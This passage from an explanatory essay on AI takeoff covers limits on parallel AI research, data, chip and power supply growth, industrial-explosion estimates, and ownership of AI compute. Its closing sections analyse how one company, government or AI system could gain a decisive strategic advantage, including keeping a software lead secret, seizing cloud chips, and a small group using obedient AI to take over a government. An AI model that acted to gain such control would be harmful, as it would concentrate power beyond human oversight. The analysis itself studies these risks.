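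If r is 1.2, slightly slower growth in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once could stop the acceleration. If that number doubles each time software efficiency does, each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the last. If it grows 1.9-fold, each doubling takes 94% as long. If it grows only 1.78-fold, the added researchers just offset the extra work each doubling requires, and there is no acceleration.

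Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies start with the same knowledge and can easily share code and records. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time increase in how many can work together. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers whose thinking varies more than people's does. Each researcher could also become more able, which would speed up progress without adding more researchers to coordinate.

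Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that historical values of r cannot establish this, because parallelisation technology has usually kept up with a human workforce that grew slowly. He proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents get the same fixed period to work on one problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Researchers could measure the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of a long project.

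METR measured how an AI agent's results on NanoGPT improve with spending. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's curve comes from a single run and cannot show whether crowding or a shortage of easy improvements caused the slowdown. It suggests that in mid-2026 a developer could not speed up progress on this problem just by paying for more AI labour.

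### Data

Better algorithms may also matter less than better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, appeared almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho's essay for Epoch AI draws on Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add AI-written training material. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

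If Millidge is right, researchers who only improved algorithms would soon run short of training data. Some past gains, such as those from removing duplicates and rubbish from web data, also cannot be repeated. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without producing a more capable leading model.

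The main reply is that AI can produce data too. Much of the newer spending goes to environments for reinforcement learning, sets of tasks with a way to score the results. AI systems could design these, and Ho thinks it possible that better environments alone could drive a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of data to be easier to expand and automate than text from the web.

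The reply is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of AI research. A data shortage is therefore more likely to limit AI's usefulness in other fields than to stop AI from improving AI. Generating and checking the data would still use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

### Caps, delays and the need for more chips

If labour cannot fully replace experimental compute, a shortage of compute would cap the speed of research. The need to run some experiments one after another would also cap it. Adding researchers would not raise either cap, but better software could, by making experiments use less compute or shortening the sequences. Even if research could speed up at most 32-fold, for several months software could improve faster than it ever has.

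Poor coordination and a lack of suitable data are more likely to delay the acceleration than to prevent it, because AI researchers can work on both problems. The delay could be long if coordination methods improve more slowly than the workforce grows, or if the missing data can come only from experience in the world.

Only more chips may overcome two of the constraints. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, and some experiments have to be nearly as large as the runs they are meant to improve. If both are common, a software explosion would be short, and developers would need more hardware to use its remaining ideas. The evidence so far does not show how common they are, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips might gain a few years' worth of progress or much more.

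## How fast chips and electricity supply can grow

The third disputed point is how quickly a developer with superior software could get more chips and the electricity to run them, which it will need once it can get no more out of its first chips. It can copy an algorithm in minutes, but it has to wait for factories and power stations.

### The stock of chips and its power supply

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that draws on company accounts and press reports, measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Chips take time to install, so perhaps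 12 to 16 million of these were running.

The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, but newer figures point to a slower rate. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

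The two growth rates are compatible, because after a surge in sales the stock grows faster than sales until it catches up. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will grow 2.7-fold to about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Its growth will then gradually fall towards 2.5-fold. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies the stock by 36, compared with 16 for 2.5-fold growth.

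Counting only the operations chips can perform may understate the growth that matters most for automated research, because running AI agents also takes fast memory and fast links between chips, and both have improved. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold.

Growth at this pace is expensive. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of those chips, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. If spending doubled each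 year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. The world could easily afford that only if its economy were already growing much faster.

Electricity is a smaller constraint worldwide than at any one site. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025, including their servers, networks and cooling, would take about 30 gigawatts. Over a year that comes to about 260 terawatt-hours, a little under 1% of the world's electricity. Actual use is probably lower, because the estimate is based on every chip running at its rated power and some chips had not yet been installed.

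A single large AI data center can need as much power as a small city. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Together, the two trends imply that computing capacity per watt at the record-setting sites grows by about 40% a year.

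If the world stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving as it has, AI's demand for power will grow by about 75% a year. It would reach roughly 160 gigawatts at the end of 2028, nearly 5% of the electricity the world uses today, and 490 gigawatts at the end of 2030, or 14%. So far, AI has expanded quickly by taking a slightly larger share of a huge electricity supply. As that share grows, AI's expansion will depend increasingly on how fast the supply itself grows.

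### From a chip design to a running data centre

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, but TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading-edge ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging line then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, which goes into a server in a data centre. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines the main choke points besides TSMC itself.

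| Step | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| Bringing a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a useful stock | Many months |
| Building a new chip factory | 2 to 3 years |
| Installing chips after delivery | Weeks to 3 months |
| Building one of the largest data centres, starting from empty land | Just under 2 years |
| Doubling a country's electricity generation in an all-out expansion | About 4 years |

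The factory figure comes from TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, whom the podcast SuperDataScience quotes as saying there are no shortcuts. The electricity figure is a projection from an economic model by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Some steps can overlap. A developer can build the data centre while its chips are still in production, so the total delay is closer to the longest step than to the sum of all the steps.

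AI chip designers can expand their use of some inputs much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production, which makes the processors. If these designers outbid every maker of phones and computers, existing factories could supply them with about eight times as many processors as in 2025, but enough memory for only about 10% more than in 2025.

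Packaging was the tightest of these inputs until TSMC expanded it during 2025, and then memory became the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC planned to nearly quadruple its monthly packaging output by late 2026, but Wei said customers had already booked all of it through the year. Memory makers can switch some production from ordinary phone and computer memory to memory for AI chips, but they need new factories to expand further. Better software can relieve the shortage sooner, because halving the memory a model needs allows twice as many copies to run on the same stacks.

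Lithography machines could be the next limit. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives ASML's output as about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. According to the notes, making a gigawatt of AI chips per year takes 3.5 machines, so the 700 or so that should exist by 2030 could make chips for at most 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year. In the projection above, AI's demand for power grows by about 210 gigawatts during 2030 alone. The interview figures are second-hand and rough. If they are approximately right, chip production would reach this limit around 2030, or earlier if the machines also had to make chips for phones and computers, and more spending could not quickly remove it.

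Large transformers (the devices that change the voltage of a power supply) and new grid connections often take years to obtain. Some builders avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, which helps explain how the largest data centres can open within two years. This only works while turbines and fuel are available.

The supply of AI chips is already tight. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. If there were plenty of spare chips, rental prices would fall as newer chips came out.

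### Three years with perfect software

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips. Suppose a laboratory of that size suddenly has perfect AI software, but factories, builders and utilities work no faster than they do now. Suppose also that the laboratory earns enough to double its share of the world's chips within three months and then hold that share, while the world stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

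Within three months, the laboratory could train about one new generation of models. It could install chips that had already arrived and rent more from cloud companies. The five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so the laboratory would have plenty to bid for. The world's stock of chips would grow by about a quarter, and if the laboratory also doubled its share of that stock, it would have about 2.5 times its original computing power. It could finish designing a much better chip, but could not have any ready to use by then.

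After 12 months, the world would have 2.5 times as many chips, and the laboratory would have five times its original compute. Almost all the new chips would come from factories already built or under construction on the first day. Some might use improved designs, but the supply of memory would still limit their number. OpenAI recently quadrupled its compute in a year with ordinary software, so perfect software would have sped up the growth of the laboratory's compute only slightly. Nearly all of the laboratory's extra progress in the first year would come from algorithms and data.

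After 36 months, chip factories that the laboratory ordered on the first day would be starting production, and the first new data centres would have been running for a year. On the same assumptions, the laboratory's compute would have grown 31-fold. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, this would take about 21 gigawatts. That is a lot for one company, but OpenAI already forecasts data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

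Better chips could add much more compute. Forethought thinks chip technology could improve about a hundredfold without a new paradigm. Chips made in the third year would be 60% of the stock by number. If each were ten times better than the trend, the laboratory's compute would have grown about 200-fold.

| Time since the start | Main source of new chips | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Renting, and installing chips already delivered | 2.5-fold |
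| 12 months | Existing factories | 5-fold |
| 36 months | Existing and new factories, present designs | 31-fold |
| 36 months | The same, with tenfold better chips in the third year | 200-fold |

The last row holds only if the new design works almost the first time and needs no more memory or packaging than the old one. The example also assumes that software cannot shorten any lead time, though perfect software would surely shorten some, for instance by planning construction better or finding faults in a production line sooner. How much it could do without better machines is one of the main uncertainties about an industrial explosion.

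### AI directing people, then robots building robots

An industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration of physical production, in which AI and robots build more factories, chips, power plants and robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that one would start after an intelligence explosion and go more slowly, because machines take longer to build than software takes to train. They also think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

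In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A person with a headset could follow expert instructions for wiring a building or repairing a machine, and a factory manager could have AI analyse every delay at once. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the possible gain from existing differences in productivity between workers and between firms. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above average, roughly the top one in a thousand, produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying these ranges gives a 2.7- to 7-fold gain. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to about tenfold, partly because people who lose office jobs could move into physical work.

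Tenfold is probably too high for the first few years. Some firms are more productive because they have better machines, which instructions cannot supply. A building crew that works twice as well still needs concrete and steel, and suppliers cannot increase their output tenfold just because their staff make fewer mistakes. Even a doubling of output would matter, though, because it could come before anyone had built a capable robot and might shorten the lead times in the example above.

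In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies, factories that made only more factories would replicate themselves in about two years. They base this on US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital it used. They think better management by AI could cut the time to a year or less.

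Their second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. The simplest version gives five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, mainly because the first robots could take the best-paid work and use existing factories, advantages that would not last. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the people who now design robots and manage their production. After considering how the real world differs from these simple cases, they settle on a first doubling time of "a few years".

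Later growth depends on how quickly robots get easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If robots follow the same learning curve as the economy as a whole, that would take about three doublings. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take.

| Doublings in number before growth is twice as fast | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
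|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| Growth never speeds up | 10 years | 30 years |

All of these times are extremely short by historical standards, but only the most favourable case, which still takes two years, comes close to the speed of a software explosion.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robot numbers could grow at most. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple a model for machines that have to rebuild an economy. A pair of fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, could in ideal conditions have about 200 adult descendants in eight days. Rat populations take around six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks. In a possible third stage, the machines would be microscopic, since small things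 are generally faster to build.

The biological examples show that physics allows rapid replication, but they are weaker evidence about how fast industry can grow. A fruit fly starts with food that other organisms have already made, while industry has to mine copper, refine silicon and build the trucks that deliver them. The learning-curve calculation is also unreliable when extended too far, because a trend from ordinary manufacturing does not hold across nine orders of magnitude. Under Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive assumptions, it gives a doubling time of less than a second.

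### Binder's calculation from input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a different method, which doesn't require guesses about future robots. It relies on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

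Binder assumed that robots do all the work and that technology stays as it was in 2017, and calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could copy itself, with each industry expanding in the right proportion to supply the others. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half of its output and left the rest for people, it would double every 20 months.

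Today's economy grows far more slowly because it lacks workers for additional factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Robots would remove this limit. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock.

Annual doubling describes an economy that is already fully automated. Binder also modelled how the present economy would get there, which is more relevant to the first few years. Investors would bid for machinery, materials and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Factories might hire more people during the boom. Total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double because it is already a large industry that needs a lot of equipment, but the next doubling would take only two.

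Binder assumes neither new science nor superintelligence, so his calculation is a useful check on Davidson and Hadshar's. The two calculations agree fairly closely on how fast a mature robot economy could grow. They are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting that they compare factory output with physical capital.

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, discusses why it would make sense for an economy growing this fast to build cheaper, more disposable infrastructure than today's. If output doubles every year, the economy will be 32 times as large by the time a factory built to last five years wears out. Building the factory to last fifty years would use up scarce materials early on, and its later output would be tiny relative to the economy. Cheaper construction could therefore make growth faster than tables from 2017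 imply.

### Materials, skill and testing

Binder answers the most familiar objection, that materials would run out, by arguing that mining is only about 1% of output. Even if mining became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 9%. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would take closer to two years than one to double. Davidson and Hadshar add that material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways of mining.

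This is a good argument against the claim that materials set a permanent limit, but a weaker one against the claim that they would cause delays. Past economies grew by a few per cent a year, which left decades to open mines and develop substitutes. An economy that doubles every year needs twice as much copper each year as the year before. Unless robots can open mines much faster than people do, growth would have to pause for materials even if there were plenty in the ground.

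Skill is harder to capture in an input-output table, which shows how much a chip factory spends on lithography machines but not that only one company knows how to make them. Much of that knowledge exists only in the experience of the company's engineers and suppliers. TSMC's rivals have failed to take much of the leading-edge market despite having a great deal of money and a strong incentive, which suggests that such knowledge is hard to copy.

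Binder argues that tasks AI cannot do would limit production less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers whose other tasks AI had taken over could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, as they could with carrying boxes up stairs. Polishing the mirrors for a lithography machine takes years to learn, so workers who moved to it would be of little help until then. However, an AI system that learned such a skill could copy it to every robot, so each such task would probably cause a delay only once.

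Testing may be the hardest delay to shorten. A leading-edge wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips, spends roughly three months in production. An engineer who changes one of the first steps may have to wait that long to see how the finished chips perform. Ten changes in a row, each depending on the result of the last, would take two and a half years. AI could reduce the number of full cycles by simulating the process, inspecting half-finished wafers and trying many changes at once, but the final test of a new process has to use a real wafer.

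These objections are strongest for the first few years, when growth depends on a handful of specialised factories. They are also stronger for chips than for buildings or solar panels. They make a physical explosion within months very unlikely, but they do not rule one out over a decade or two.

### How far physics would allow growth to go

The physical limits are very distant. Beyond software improvements, Forethought sees room for growth by a factor of about a million from better chips, which would then approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. It sees room for a further factor of 100,000 from making more chips and running them on energy from Earth.

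A 100,000-fold increase on today's 30 gigawatts would be 3 million gigawatts, or about 1.5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, or 33 years if each doubling took two years. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation for robots. If 5% of the sunlight powered humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person. Companies have so far built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots.

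Life on Earth would become difficult long before computers used all of this energy. If the 3 million gigawatts came from nuclear power, the waste heat would average about 6 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, compared with about 4 watts from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar power would take up land but add less heat, because the ground already absorbs much of the sunlight that panels would collect.

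Data centres in a suitable orbit would have sunlight almost all the time and wouldn't compete with farming for land. But a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than three square kilometres of solar panels, assuming they turn 22% of the light into electricity. With no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, it would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators at room temperature. Rockets would have to lift all of this, along with the chips, and repairs would be difficult. Such data centres are physically possible, and cheap launches or factories in space could eventually overcome these difficulties.

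Companies are currently building much more ordinary data centers. Every site that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 is on the ground, and the builders of the next ones are competing with everyone else for memory, turbines and grid connections.

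## Whether one system or its owner could control most computing power

Only a few companies compete for memory, turbines and grid connections, and five of them already own most of the world's AI chips. The fourth disputed point is whether fast progress in AI would let a single company, government or AI system gain most of the world's computing power.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself.

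Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share has fallen over time. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is hard to measure, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. But even the top of ChinaTalk's range is less than Google owns.

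American companies therefore already hold a large majority of computing power, although no single company does. These figures assign computing power to the country where its owner has its headquarters, but US cloud companies often build data centres in other countries.

Owners also rent out many of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the leading developers use. The last column of the table assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

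| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The ranges for the first two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so DeepMind cannot use all of it. Developers also rent from their competitors. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A developer that rents chips this way can use them only while the owner honours the contract.

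### Two kinds of majority

A company that has 10% of the world's chips, about OpenAI's share, and buys every new one would hold half of the total in about six months if the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has in recent years. Everyone else would keep the other 90% of today's stock, so the company would reach half when the total is 1.8 times today's. The table shows how much longer this takes if the company buys only some of the new chips, or if the stock grows at the slower rate that newer data suggest.

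| Share of new chips the company buys | Time to hold half if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year | If it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 10 months | 13 months |
| 60% | 16 months | 21 months |
| 50% | Never | Never |

The scenario in the top row would be extremely expensive. Six months of the world's spending on AI chips and data centres is nearly $500 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all of 2026, though most of that is rent, which spreads the cost of a chip over several years. In every auction, all other buyers would also have to drop out or be outbid.

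A company that merely grew faster than the rest would need much longer. If it quadrupled its compute every year while the world's total tripled, its share would rise from 10% to 50% in about five and a half years. Epoch AI gives a similar example for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose joint share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. Such a path leads to two dominant users, neither with a clear majority.

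The company could also gain a majority of the world's effective compute without buying more chips. If its software gets ten times as much out of each chip, its 10 units do the work of 100, compared with 90 for everyone else. This gives it about 53% of the total.

These two majorities give different kinds of control. A company with half the chips decides what runs on them, and nobody else can use them at the same time. A company with half the effective compute but only a tenth of the chips has taken no electricity or land from its rivals, who can still use the other nine-tenths as before. If they get the better algorithm, the company's share drops back to 10% as soon as they install it. Its lead may also be tenfold only for some purposes. Software that lets AI research use a tenth of the computing power might not help the systems that choose advertisements, which occupy many of Meta's chips.

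Either kind could still bring great economic power. If AI can do most work, the amount of AI an actor can run matters in much the same way as the size of a workforce does today. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by thezvi, makes this point about a world in which nobody is fully dominant.

### How long a lead would last

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four months, according to the title of a May 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Edwards and Emberson, cited by Chan and colleagues. The gap between the leading laboratories is harder to measure, because each releases models on its own schedule and uses them internally first. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. A month later, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks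 that take its staff days. The two companies use different measures and assess their own systems, but their reports suggest that the gap is months rather than years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a technological lead of a few months could be decisive. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but thought that several times in the past 300 years, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. A single new warship could defeat whole fleets of an older type, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should therefore be enough.

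Kokotajlo also answered Hanson's objection that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world. He argued that a project wouldn't need to, because it could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. He thought leaks would not speed up as much as research, since people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI system could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

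The historical comparison is weaker for control than for battle, because an army that wins every battle still has to govern the territory. But Kokotajlo reported a more serious mistake of his own in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), where he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 a year, so the rival is two years behind. If shared progress makes everyone ten times faster, the rival discovers 500 a year and needs ten weeks to catch up. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay two years ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars sped up by a strong wind behind them. The second car then trails by less time, even if the distance between them grows a little.

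The correction applies only to progress that the projects share. If developers keep their automated research to themselves, a software explosion would be much more like two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The cars stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they accelerate. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

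The next table shows what a private lead would be worth to a company with 10% of the world's chips. It assumes that all its rivals follow the same path with the same time lag and copy nothing. The first two rows use low and high estimates of recent software progress. The third uses the pace just after full automation in the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

| Pace of software progress | Share of effective compute with a four-month lead | Lead needed to hold half |
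|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 14% | 2 years |
| Tenfold a year | 19% | 11 months |
| Doubling every 11 days | Over 99% | 5 weeks |

At today's pace, a four-month lead adds little to what a company's chips already give it. In a software explosion, the same lead would be overwhelming if it lasted, but if rivals cut it to two weeks, the company's share would fall to about 21%. A fast takeoff therefore makes software dominance possible with a small lead, but it also makes any leak or successful copy far more valuable to rivals.

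Secrets may be easier to keep once AI does the research. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that no person would then have the crucial knowledge, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or recruit as a spy. The commenter also expects the leader's systems to be much better at defending their computers than a rival's would be at attacking them. Such secrecy is plausible for the details of an algorithm, but rivals can learn a great deal from knowing that something works. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Anyone who sells access to a model also lets competitors train on its answers.

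A leader that releases nothing would avoid this problem but lose the revenue. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had gone for years without a profit because its parent company covered its losses. Such funding may be enough to protect a software lead for a year or two, but it would not pay for most of the world's new chips.

### Using a lead to get more chips

The most straightforward way for a company to gain control of most computing power is to rent it with revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, to about $6 billion. A company whose software earns ten times as much per chip as its competitors' can offer far more rent than they can, and cloud companies would gladly accept. It could then use a large share of the world's chips without owning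 any. However, Google and Meta want many of their chips for their own AI, and other customers already have contracts for chips. The price would also rise as the company tried to rent the last available chips.

Owning most of the chips would still not amount to economic dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) includes a scenario in which one company gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most compute, and then tries to outproduce the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for nine months would need to double its capital every month, to reach $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, catching up would take more than eight years. Forethought calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company would succeed. It later raised its estimate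 because the company would have AI from after a software explosion, which could design faster-growing machines.

A government could gain control of most computing power much sooner. The United States has legal authority over companies that own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, so it could get a majority by taking control of their chips rather than buying its own. Kokotajlo imagined leading AI companies that "go quiet" and receive almost unlimited money from investors or the state. Taking over the cloud companies would cut off their customers, including other parts of the government, and would depend on the cooperation of the courts and the companies' staff. For chips in foreign data centres, another country would control the police and the power supply. These obstacles are political, though, and a government might overcome them in weeks in an emergency.

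Control of a supply-chain chokepoint can stop rivals from growing, but it does not provide any compute. If an actor with an eighth of the world's chips could get no more while the world stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 2% in two years. US export controls have had a milder effect on China. After tighter rules interrupted official sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least on rated performance. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is significant but unlikely to supply the millions of chips that China would need to get close to the American companies. The controls have also proved easy to change. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200.

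No one controls the whole supply chain, since its main choke points are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. A coalition that included all three could withhold chips from nearly anyone, but if it lost a member, it might be unable to make advanced chips itself.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might not need to seize anything. Forethought considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy simply by growing faster. The argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because output can pay for more AI and robots, which then produce more output. If growth is proportional to size, output follows this equation:

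Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

Here Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one economy produces 60% of world output and a separate economy produces 40%, and they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger economy produces 69% of the total after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. With exponential growth at equal rates, its share would stay at 60%.

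The first objection is that other countries could trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain relative to other countries could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

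Cutting off trade would also be costly, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought supposes that a sudden break might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of total output would still be ahead, and could recover quickly if its economy doubled every year. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

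Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries behind the leader can copy its discoveries, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The AI might also do much of its work abroad. An American system could tell workers in Germany how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build more there. American AI companies would be eager to sell this service, and if they competed hard enough on price, the German firms would keep most of the gains.

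The American government would have to ban such sales, which would make the country poorer at first and send customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought thinks a single country would do this only if it were exceptionally well coordinated, for instance after a small group had used obedient AI to take over the government. More likely, the United States and its allies would extend export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. Members of this coalition might worry that some of them would later do the same to the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement could reassure them.

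An economic lead might also be temporary. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, others can catch up, unless it has used its lead to take something they can't copy. Forethought's example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest could make its lead permanent. Nothing close to this could happen in the first years of a takeoff, but the same reasoning applies to land and power stations on Earth. A leader could buy them with the proceeds from its software and still own them after others had copied the software.

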